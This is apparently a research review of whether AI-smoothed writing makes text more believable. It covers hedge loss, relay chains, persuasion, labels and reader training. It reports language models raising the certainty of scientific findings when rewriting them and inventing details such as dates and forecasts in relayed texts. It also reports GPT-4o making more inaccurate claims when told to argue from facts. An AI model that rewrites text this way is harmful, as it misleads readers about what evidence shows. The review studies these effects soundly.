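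The original study's ratings favour the explanation based on weak human paragraphs. Writers whose own paragraphs made them seem less confident than 90% of the others gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence from AI, while those who already seemed more confident than 90% of the others gained only 2.6. Chance exaggerates this contrast. Only about ten people rated each paragraph, so one that happened to get harsh raters would look weak beside almost any alternative. But apparent confidence also varied less among the AI paragraphs than among the human ones (standard deviations of 20.5 and 24.1), as we would expect if AI mostly helped the weaker writers.

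Even if weak originals explain the pattern, the gains in trust and persuasion are real, and people who write poorly may benefit most from AI. We don't know whether the models repaired these paragraphs by wording them better or by supplying missing reasons. We can't tell from the trust and persuasion studies, because they used only paragraphs that models had written from bullet points, and the models chose much of the supporting detail themselves. Repeating both studies with the rewritten full paragraphs would be a much better test of wording.

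The trust game also doesn't show that AI misled anyone. The authors never decided how much money to return, because the experimenters paid every reader one and a half times what she handed over. Readers who trusted more therefore earned more, but we don't know whether the authors would have deserved that trust.

The quality of the human writers may help explain why Bai and colleagues found no persuasive advantage for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, since some of their human writers were competing for a prize. Röttger and colleagues also used much newer models, so the two results are not directly comparable.

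The amount of content seems to matter a lot when a model argues with someone live. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI kept its lead over elite debaters even after they received coaching, and lost it only when the researchers limited the AI to human amounts of text. If the restricted AI still wrote as smoothly as before, smooth wording can't have been enough to give it an advantage. But the restriction may also have affected how the AI phrased its arguments, and changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to believe a factual claim.

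### Whether ease explains the difference

Even a clear wording effect would not show that felt ease caused it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) studied the role of ease in an experiment with 297 people who had a background in computer science. Each person edited three abstracts of published papers so that reviewers would accept them. Some received the original abstracts and others received versions by GPT-4o, and half of all participants did not know where their abstracts came from. After editing each abstract, they said how likely reviewers were to accept it.

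Among editors who did not know the source, those given GPT-4o's abstracts were 2.34 points more confident than those given the originals. (The slider ran from 0 to 50 according to the paper's text, but from 0 to 100 according to a caption.) They also rated their abstracts as more readable, at 73.0 out of 100 compared with 67.9 for the originals. When the researchers adjusted for these readability ratings, the gap in confidence fell to 1.25 points and was no longer significant.

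GPT-4o's abstracts scored 5.07 points higher for readability, and each additional point of readability was associated with 0.22 more points of confidence. Multiplying these gives 1.12 points, which is roughly how much the gap shrank after the adjustment. Readability therefore accounted for just under half of the extra confidence.

Hazra and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that readability explains most of the difference. A gap of 1.25 points could be real even though it was not statistically significant. When they also adjusted for gender and education, GPT-4o's advantage was 2.24 points, almost as large as before any adjustment, and significant again (p = 0.024). Because the result changes this much with the choice of adjustments, it is weak evidence of how much of the difference readability explains.

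The editors were also predicting what reviewers would do rather than judging whether an abstract was true. Their extra confidence was misplaced, since reviewers accepted 71% of the edited GPT-4o abstracts and 73% of the edited originals, which was not a significant difference.

A more basic problem is that the same figures could arise even if ease had no effect on confidence. Suppose each editor forms an overall impression of an abstract, and each extra point of this impression adds half a point of confidence. If GPT-4o's abstracts raise the impression by 5 points, confidence rises by 2.5. Suppose also that the editor's readability rating equals this impression plus random variation with the same variance. Adjusting for readability would then attribute 0.25 points of confidence to each point of readability, and GPT-4o's advantage would appear to fall from 2.5 to 2.5 − 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so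 readability would seem to explain half the effect despite causing none of it.

Confidence could have raised the readability ratings, because editors answered the confidence questions first. Someone who had just predicted success might have remembered the abstract as easier to read. Beliefs about a text can apparently affect how readable it seems. Editors who knew that GPT-4o had written their abstracts rated them slightly less readable than editors who received GPT-4o's abstracts without being told (p = 0.06). The evidence is marginal, but both groups' abstracts came from the same set, so any real difference must have come from what the editors believed.

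Akpinar and colleagues raise a similar problem about readers' guesses at authorship. Readers rated abstracts highly for engagement and conciseness when they believed a human had written them. That belief may have made the abstracts seem better, or readers may have inferred a human author from the quality. Because the ratings and guesses were collected at the same time, they can't show whether the belief or the judgment of quality came first.

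Röttger and colleagues found that it was also hard to change one impression of a text without changing others. In a follow-up study, they had models write several versions of each paragraph and selected the one most likely to preserve how strong the writer's opinion seemed. This roughly halved AI's tendency to make writers seem more extreme, but also reduced the gains in apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each. Statistically adjusting for clarity may therefore remove part of the effect of apparent confidence and attribute it to ease of reading.

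To show that ease of reading itself raises belief, researchers need to vary only that ease. Changing the colour of the print does this, and it had a small effect on belief in the 1999 experiment with statements about cities. But Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, found no such effect in two newer experiments, even though people read the high-contrast statements faster. Combined with earlier results, their findings suggest that the effect of colour contrast is less robust than researchers had thought.

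A sentence that is hard to see may not feel the same as one that is hard to follow, so these results do not rule out an effect of easier wording. But they make it less safe to assume that GPT-4o's matched messages seemed truer because they felt easier to read. Smooth wording can also make an author seem educated, careful or sure of the facts, and readers may have responded to those impressions instead.

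## Confident tone and detail that come with smooth wording

When a language model smooths a text, it may also make the tone more confident, add or drop details, and arrange the points more neatly. Any of these changes may make the result more believable to a reader. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, the opinion paragraphs that AI wrote for people seemed more confident and more informative as well as clearer.

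A model asked to tidy up the sentence "Artificial sweeteners may help people lose weight" might shorten it to "Artificial sweeteners help people lose weight". Dropping "may" changes the content of the claim, although it seems to change only the tone. If a large trial later found that sweeteners make no difference to weight, the shorter sentence would have been false all along, while the original would still have been a fair account of what researchers knew at the time.

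Some hedges only add politeness, like the "perhaps" in "Could you perhaps close the window?" A useful test of whether a change affects content or only wording is whether any fact could make one version wrong and leave the other right. By this test, detail is content, because "62% of residents" can be wrong when "most residents" is right. Organisation is usually wording, since moving the conclusion to the top changes no claim. But if a model joins "The factory closed" and "Crime rose" with "so", it adds the claim that the closure caused the rise in crime.

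### Hedges that vanish in rewriting

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a finding when they rewrite it. They gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from research papers and asked for either a paraphrase or a sentence fit for the *New York Times*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewrite with the original, both unlabeled, and picked the one that stated the finding more confidently, if either did. It judged every pair in both orders, in case the order affected its choice.

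By this measure, the models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of findings when paraphrasing and 44% to 75% when writing news. Most of the changes were slight. In the news versions, 4% to 16% of findings changed clearly. Real news reports of the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, including slight changes, but the comparison is rough because journalists had other aims and more information than the models did.

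Belem and colleagues describe a general bias towards greater certainty, but not every model has it. These are the results for news rewriting from the smallest and largest version they tested in each family:

| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
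| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it about two and a half times as often as it lowered it. To some extent, the models also pulled findings towards a middling level of confidence. Across both scientific tasks, four of the five main models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most hedged findings, and models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most confident ones.

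Cutting words explains some of the increases in certainty, because hedges take up space and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain. But it can't explain all of them, because several models still raised certainty about half the time in news versions within one word of the original's length. Some used stronger verbs, such as "discovered".

Small changes in wording can also add up. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports five times in a row. In one example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) changed to "may be present" and later to "are present". Each change looks like rephrasing, but together they turned a possible condition into a definite one.

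When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same degree of certainty, the average rate of changes in certainty in news rewriting fell only from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes were split more evenly between increases and decreases. Telling a model to keep the facts does not guarantee that it will keep the hedges, so researchers who use a model's rewrite to isolate the effect of wording need to check the hedges sentence by sentence.

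People often disagree about whether a sentence has become more certain. To check GPT-5.4-mini's judgements, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 of the pairs. Agreement among them was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's judgements had a correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical person, so the measure captures something people perceive.

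If people disagree this much with both sentences in front of them, a reader who sees only the rewrite may not notice a slight change in tone. The change can still mislead her into thinking that researchers have established something they only suspect. The judges in this study rated how confident the sentences sounded, not how much they believed them, so we need other evidence on credibility.

### A news story after a hundred retellings

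In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured credibility after passing texts through a machine version of the telephone game. Google's Gemini 3 Flash received a text with instructions to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message and the same instructions, and so on for 100 steps. A final step rewrote the message for a human reader.

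One of the texts was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it and ran the chain 100 times. By the end, the text had shrunk to about 50 words and an average of 8.8 details, or 34%, survived. Most losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived every time, and the cost of the project usually lasted well, but half of the hedges were gone after a single retelling.

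The relayed version that the researchers showed to readers also changed the content it kept. In the original, a councilman who had voted against the plan predicted cost overruns, citing a parks project that had gone 40% over budget. The relayed version stated as fact that the planned project "faces significant risks", including "potential budget overruns of up to 40%", which turned one opponent's warning, based on a different project, into an unattributed forecast. It also said that work would start in January 2024, although the original gave no year. Both sentences read smoothly, and a reader without the original would have no reason to question either.

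On average, people who read the original answered 3.24 of four factual questions correctly (81%), and those who read the relayed version answered 1.69 (42%). The relayed version scored lower because it left out the answers to two of the questions, which almost nobody then got right, not because smooth prose had harmed readers' memory. On the other two questions, 78% and 88% of its readers were correct. They also seem to have noticed that something was missing, since they gave the article a lower rating for telling them enough (2.86 on a seven-point scale, against 3.49 for the original).

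### Toned down and more credible

The credibility ratings come from a separate experiment, so they don't show that the same readers trusted a text more while learning less from it. For that experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to extremely assertive. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, all ten scored close to 4.4, with the hedged texts becoming more assertive and the assertive ones less so.

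About 200 people then read one hedged and one assertive text, either both in the original or both in a relayed version. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Hedged: original | Hedged: relayed | Assertive: original | Assertive: relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
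| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

Source credibility, meaning the author's credibility, rose by 0.64 points for the hedged text and 0.90 points for the assertive one. Agreement with the next two statements, which are closer to message credibility, also rose.

Greater confidence can't fully explain why both texts gained credibility. The hedged text became surer, but the assertive text became less sure and gained even more credibility.

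Greater polish in the relayed texts could explain both results, and so could a moderate tone that suited the subject better. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe these texts as more polished, but they did not ask readers about polish or ease of reading. They did ask whether the author's confidence was appropriate, and ratings on that question improved for both texts.

The original wording was also so extreme that almost any ordinary version would have seemed more credible, even a clumsy one. In the hedged text, it was "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar". The assertive text referred to an "irrefutable fact" and results "beyond question". Easier reading could well have helped the hedged text, which had too many qualifications to follow easily. It is less likely to explain the gain for the assertive text, which was bombastic but already easy to follow.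 That gain was the larger of the two, and it probably came more from moderating the claims than from smoothing the wording.

Moderating the tone also changed the claims. The relayed version of the assertive text was a single sentence saying only that people use sweeteners in place of sugar to cut calories and control their weight. Even someone who thinks sweeteners are useless could accept that, because it describes only why people use them. A weak claim is always at least as likely to be true as a stronger claim that implies it, so readers were right to trust this version more, and they could have done so without paying attention to its style.

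The hedged text gained content when it was relayed. The original mentioned only "scattered observations", called an effect on calorie intake speculative and said that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The relayed version cited "recent research", stated an initial drop in calories as fact and said that people typically compensate by eating more later in the day. This gave readers apparent evidence and a mechanism to explain it.

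Readers' intentions were consistent with these changes in content. The relayed version of the hedged text included a reason to doubt sweeteners, and readers were somewhat less willing to use them after reading it than after reading the original (2.53 against 2.93, p = 0.06). After the bland version of the assertive text, their willingness was exactly the same as after the original.

The pairing of the texts may have exaggerated the gains. People in the original group read both that the link between sweeteners and weight was "merely hypothetical" and that it was beyond question. This contradiction could have lowered their ratings of whichever text they read second, and the relayed versions contradicted each other much less. Each text also had only one relayed version, and another chain might have produced a more or less credible one.

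Researchers could test polish separately from tone by keeping the claim and its hedge the same and varying only the grammar. For example, they could compare "Artificial sweeteners may help some people lose weight" with "Artificial sweeteners, it may be they help some people for losing weight". If polish matters, readers should believe the first version more, although both express the same confidence. Tone is harder to isolate because changing it usually changes the claim too.

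### Neater structure, fewer arguments

In the same project, texts that became better organised lost some of their appeal. One original described three views on how organisations should handle personal data, with phrases such as "One perspective emphasizes". After 100 steps, it had become a numbered list of three trade-offs. On seven-point scales, readers thought the list presented the perspectives less fairly than the original did (4.85 against 5.90) and felt they understood the issue less well (3.39 against 4.71).

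One rewrite cut a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker from 273 words to two sentences about a "four-pillar framework", and its fairness rating fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Both rewrites named the considerations but left out nearly all the arguments, so these results show that neat structure did not make up for missing content, not that readers dislike neat structure. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not ask whether these texts were credible.

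The list also changed how the disagreement appeared. If readers are told that some people want strict limits on data while others want broad access, they can ask who these people are and what they stand to gain. A heading such as "Trust vs. Effectiveness" presents the same conflict as a feature of the subject, without mentioning the people who disagree. Researchers could better isolate the effect of organisation by keeping every sentence and changing only the order.

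### More facts, more persuasion, less accuracy

Detail is more strongly linked to persuasion than neat structure is, at least in conversation. In experiments with 76,977 British adults, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change participants' minds about political issues through conversation. In each conversation, the model received one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or provide facts and evidence.

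Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best. They led the models to move people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Sets of instructions that produced more of these claims tended to be more persuasive (r = 0.76), and each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain. The instructions may also have had other effects, such as making the model sound more like an expert.

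When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more claims, but a smaller share of them were accurate. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Assuming 25 and 10 claims, the number of accurate claims roughly doubled, from about 8 to 15 or 16, while the number of inaccurate claims rose more than fourfold, from about 2 to 9 or 10.

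Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all the experiments, they found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive, after adjusting for the total number of claims. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so few people could have checked 25 claims. They may have responded to how much evidence there seemed to be, without being able to tell which parts were false.

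These results suggest that part of what readers take for good writing may be a large supply of facts, though the evidence comes from conversations, not articles, and concerns changes of opinion rather than credibility. The results also fit the finding that AI lost its lead over elite debaters when researchers limited it to the amount of text a human would produce.

Length can also affect how much people trust an answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers, although the answers were no more accurate. Belem and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people rely too much on confident output. A longer explanation may give more reasons, or it may give the same reasons in more words. Either way, users had no good reason to be more confident, because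 length did not indicate whether the answer was right.

Invented detail doesn't always make a text more convincing. Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed a plain social media post by someone who was moving to Seattle for a new job and whose last day at the old one was March 15. The relayed version gave March 15 as the start date of the new job and added that the person was looking for housing near a light rail line. Readers found this version much less genuine than the original (3.72 against 5.25 out of 7). It was also written in the third person, about "a user", which may have put them off more than the details did.

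### Readable or faithful translations

Readers sometimes prefer a faithful text to a smoother one if they can compare both with the original. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people to try a translation tool. The tool appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back, but the researchers had prepared all the results in advance. It displayed the original beside each result. Some results were ChatGPT paraphrases that prioritized readability. The others were the same paraphrases after a researcher had restored content that ChatGPT had simplified or left out.

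Half of the originals were simple stories and half were passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, whose sentences averaged 72 words. For the stories, people rated the faithful versions 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale of translation quality (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.92) and also trusted the tool more. For the philosophy, the difference in rated quality was only 0.02 points (interval −0.38 to 0.41).

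The faithful versions kept more of the original in both cases. On a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, they scored 0.71 for the stories and 0.45 for the philosophy, while the readable versions scored 0.38 and 0.14. Yet readers rated the faithful versions higher only for the stories. Perhaps they could not follow Marcus Aurelius well enough to see what was missing. Ease of reading may also have made up for the losses, since the readable versions' advantage on the Flesch scale was larger for the philosophy (14 points) than for the stories (9). Mao and colleagues asked only for an overall rating of quality, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

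The researchers also tested the readable and faithful versions at different times rather than randomly assigning people to them. Attitudes to AI may have changed in between, although a general change would probably have affected the ratings of stories and philosophy alike. Because there were only two texts of each kind, the difference between stories and philosophy could also be due to something particular to these passages.

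The result for the stories is still evidence that readers don't always favour the smoother text. These readers could see the original, and they preferred the version that kept more of what it said. Someone reading an AI summary of a medical study usually has no original beside it, so she could miss even the kinds of losses that people noticed in the simple stories.

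## Whether readers should, and can, discount fluent prose

Before language models, readers had a good reason to trust clear writing. Someone who wrote a clear post had usually put in time or had some education, and such people may also be more likely to check their facts. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) similarly argue that people use ease of reading to judge truth because they have learned that the two tend to go together. If machines have weakened that link, readers who still trust fluent prose are following an outdated rule.

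### How much good writing reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of good writing as a clue. Suppose half of all posts on a topic are accurate, and that 80% of the accurate posts but only 40% of the inaccurate ones are well written. If A means "accurate" and W means "well written", then:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

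= 0.80 × 0.5 / (0.80 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

Good writing therefore raises the chance that a post is accurate from 50% to 67%. If everyone starts using language models, and 95% of accurate posts and 90% of inaccurate ones become well written, the same calculation gives 0.475 / 0.925, or 51%, so good writing is then almost no evidence of accuracy.

Clumsy writing is still a warning sign, though the chance that a badly written post is accurate has risen from 25% to 33%. But badly written posts have fallen from 40% of the total to 7.5%, so readers seldom see this sign. A reader who believes every well-written post and rejects the rest would now be right 52.5% of the time, down from 70%.

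A reader who treated fluent writing as a sign of falsehood would now be right only 47.5% of the time, so in this example readers should ignore fluency. It would count against a post only if inaccurate posts were more often well written than accurate ones, which could happen if propagandists used language models and honest amateurs did not. If 70% of accurate posts and 90% of inaccurate ones were well written, a well-written post would have a 44% chance of being accurate.

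These percentages are invented, but *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured a real loss of this kind in job applications. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for small coding jobs with a short written proposal and an asking price, usually between $30 and $250. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score hundreds of thousands of proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they responded to the job description. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. After March 2024, the same difference in score helped only as much as a $14.85 cut.

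Proposal scores also stopped predicting good work. Before ChatGPT, each extra point went with a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the share of hired workers who finished the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards the rise was almost exactly zero, and the standard error rules out anything much above half a percentage point. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike, but a high score no longer meant that the worker had made an effort. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

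Employers had valued proposals tailored to the job. Galdin and Silbert separately scored each proposal on general qualities, such as correct English, a professional tone and relevant experience, and found that even before ChatGPT, employers would not pay significantly more for these. A worker could polish one proposal and paste it into every application, so good English was little evidence of effort on a particular job. The study shows that a written clue can lose its value, but fluency alone may have mattered little to employers in this market even before ChatGPT.

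*Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, reports that language models improve the letters of weaker applicants most. This supports another part of the example, in which the invented figures rose by 50 points for inaccurate posts and only 15 for accurate ones. The practical damage is less certain. In a simulation by Galdin and Silbert in which proposals revealed nothing, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often. But *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also uses data from Freelancer, finds no evidence that weaker signals have changed wages or the share of jobs filled. Employers on Freelancer can still consult other evidence about a worker.

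Employers also adjusted quickly. A proposal three points better raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40% before ChatGPT, but by only about 10% after the site introduced its AI tool in April 2023. People can evidently stop rewarding a cue that no longer indicates quality. But unlike an employer, who finds out whether the work was any good, someone who believes a false post about a vaccine may never learn that it was false.

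### When machine text deserves its credibility

Some machine-written text gives readers better reasons to believe it than human-written text does. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested this on the social network X, where users can propose "Community Notes" that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's system proposed 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

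The system searched the web and X for evidence, and then GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note. It declined in about 36% of cases, usually because people were unlikely to find the post misleading and sometimes because there was too little evidence.

Raters in the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and machine notes about 0.10 more. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters but almost disappeared among right-leaning ones. It was also modest when the same person rated a human note and a machine note on the same post. Both notes got the same rating in 71% of these comparisons, and the machine note got the higher rating in 54% of the rest. Raters preferred the machine notes even though X marked them as AI-written.

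The machine notes did not win by being easier to read. Their average Flesch-Kincaid grade was 10.0, compared with 7.4 for the human notes, which means that they scored as harder. Raters could also attach tags to explain their ratings, and these point to sources and tone:

| Tag | Machine notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
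| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

(The first three percentages are shares of favourable or mixed ratings, and the last three are shares of unfavourable or mixed ones.)

Raters seem to have been right about the sources. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for factual reporting. On a scale from 0 to 5, the machine notes' sources averaged 3.48 and the human notes' sources 3.21. These averages cover only links to websites that the service rates, which made up 58% of the links in machine notes and 38% of those in human notes. Many of the other links were to social media posts. Nearly a fifth of human notes cited X, compared with 4% of machine notes.

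A helpful rating does not prove that a note is true, and raters tagged the two kinds of note as incorrect about equally often. But a good source gives readers evidence they can check, whoever wrote the text that cites it. Spitale and colleagues asked GPT-3 for both accurate tweets and disinformation, and it wrote both equally fluently. Readers who distrusted all of these tweets would have rejected many accurate ones. If machines make nearly every post well written, readers may still be able to use sources to tell accurate posts from inaccurate ones.

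### What labels change

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act call for labels on some AI-generated content, and these labels might lead readers to rely less on its style. Altay and Gilardi tested such labels in two experiments with 4,976 people (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, 2024). In the first, Americans saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. For each story, some people saw the original headline and others saw one that ChatGPT wrote from the article.

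An AI label on a headline lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and even on human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled.

A label has this uniform effect because it describes the author, not the claim. Suppose 60% of human posts and 50% of machine posts are true. A reader who sees an AI label is right to lower her confidence by ten points, but the label appears on true and false machine posts alike, so it changes her response bias without improving her discernment. To improve discernment, a label would have to appear more often on false posts than on true ones.

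Altay and Gilardi found that, without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human ones on a six-point scale. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines lowered their ratings by 0.21 points, almost enough to cancel that advantage, but the label lowered ratings of human headlines about as much. So readers seem to have discounted all labelled headlines by a similar amount rather than correcting for ChatGPT's wording. Whatever made ChatGPT's headlines more believable probably still influenced them.

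Their second experiment explains why. The label had no significant effect on ratings when participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its clarity and style. It lowered ratings when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and when they got no explanation. People appear to distrust AI when it supplies the content but not when it only improves the wording. A label is therefore unlikely to make them suspicious of smooth prose itself.

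Some labels have had larger effects. In *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024) gave 734 people the same GPT-written science article, and told some that an AI had written it and others that a human had. Message credibility was 0.36 standard deviations lower with the AI label, and source credibility was 0.24 lower. The difference in message credibility is about as large as the increase in belief that repetition produces. Everyone read the same article, so its content and wording can't explain the gap. But there was no unlabelled version, so some of the gap may come from the human label raising credibility.

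Readers who learn that an answer came from AI may still prefer it. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 people chose between human and machine answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. They generally preferred the machine answers, which were longer. Naming the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%. If 40% of people chose it without knowing the source, about 43% would choose it once they knew.

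Even that small shift is uncertain. It appeared only among men, and the researchers calculated their margins of error by grouping respondents by gender, which gives too few groups for that method to be reliable. The preference for machine answers is the firmer result, but people may have chosen those longer answers for their content.

Labelling a message as AI-written had no detectable effect on its persuasiveness in an experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an "expert AI model" wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and others saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label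 changed this increase by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The AI label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was.

The interval is consistent with a label reducing the persuasive effect by up to about a sixth. The experiment made a reduction harder to detect because the label called the AI an expert, which may have reassured people, and because the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors. Also, 31% of people in the unlabelled group already thought AI had written the message, so they would have learned nothing new from a label.

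More recent work also finds small or inconsistent effects. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (2026), a review of 47 studies of journalism, found that most results for credibility were null or depended on the circumstances. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (2026), readers who saw an AI label rated the texts 5.21 for trustworthiness, and readers who saw no source rated them 5.38. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.28. This is compatible with no penalty or with a small one like Altay and Gilardi's. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blogs in eleven countries, found that readers did not distrust AI text when they knew its source.

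The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle compared an AI label with a human one, while the two studies just described, with small or null results, compared an AI label with no label. Most human text carries no label, so the second comparison is the better guide to what a labelling law would do. On that evidence, labels make readers slightly more sceptical of any text that carries them, if they have any effect.

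### Suspicion without a label

Readers may also suspect AI from the style alone. Akpinar and colleagues noticed that some expert readers who did not know who had written a research summary stopped assessing the science and started looking for signs of AI, such as robotic phrasing or the word "delve". Readers who knew the source trusted the summaries more, including those that involved AI. Disclosure may have let them concentrate on the content, although they came from a field where using AI for writing is normal.

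It is harder to show that suspicion itself lowers trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews by readers who suspected AI authorship, cites evidence that people come to distrust AI writing when they believe they are seeing a mixture of human and machine text. Online reviews and social media both contain such a mixture. But readers who dislike a book may accuse its author of using AI, so when a review voices suspicion and gives a low rating, it is unclear whether the suspicion or the dislike came first.

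*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) suggests that posts can be easier to identify as AI-written without being trusted less. It finds that using AI to refine a post carried no general penalty when readers saw no label. Readers trusted one model's posts less than another's, even though the less trusted posts were harder to detect as AI. More detailed prompts made posts easier to identify as AI and also improved their ratings. If suspicion from style were the main cause of distrust, the more detectable posts should have done worse. However, these comparisons are between models and prompts, so an individual reader who becomes suspicious of a post may still trust it less.

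The same study warns that a prompt that adds new material can make a post seem more credible even though no one has verified the addition. A reader who watches for robotic phrases would miss an addition written in ordinary language.

### Teaching readers a new rule

Fluency seems to reduce suspicion. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. They usually found GPT-4o's passage easier to read and tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one, so they often chose wrongly. Without feedback, they identified the human passage only 55.4% of the time, and those who felt most certain did worse than chance.

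Other participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1% correct, and their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. Feedback also weakened the assumption that readable text is human. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the human passage seemed easier to read than when GPT-4o's did, compared with 3.4 times as high with feedback. No one told the participants which features to look for, so they worked out better rules from the feedback alone.

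These readers learned to recognise authorship, which is a different skill from recognising falsehood. They never judged whether a passage was true, and the researchers had told GPT-4o that its text did not need to be factually correct. Training like this might stop readers from assuming that polished text had a careful human author. But if they then trust everything that seems machine-written a little less, they are in effect adding their own AI label, which lowers their trust in true and false text alike. They would also mislabel text about a third of the time, even with a human passage beside the machine one.

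A more direct approach would be to change what ease means to a reader, which psychologists have done in the laboratory. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Christian Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements in which easily legible print went with falsehood and faint print with truth. They then took ease as a sign that a statement was false, reversing the usual effect. The reversal also carried over to repeated statements, although the training had used only the colour of the print. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, conclude that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people can change how they interpret that ease.

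People who learn to link ease of reading with falsehood do not always apply that lesson to other kinds of ease. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that people had more trouble learning the link when the ease came from repetition. When the researchers varied colour and repetition independently, people who had learned the link with colour did not extend it to repetition. Smooth prose differs from legible print at least as much as repetition does, so training with coloured print may do little for someone reading a chatbot's answer. Aktepe and Heck also found that the colour effect itself is unreliable.

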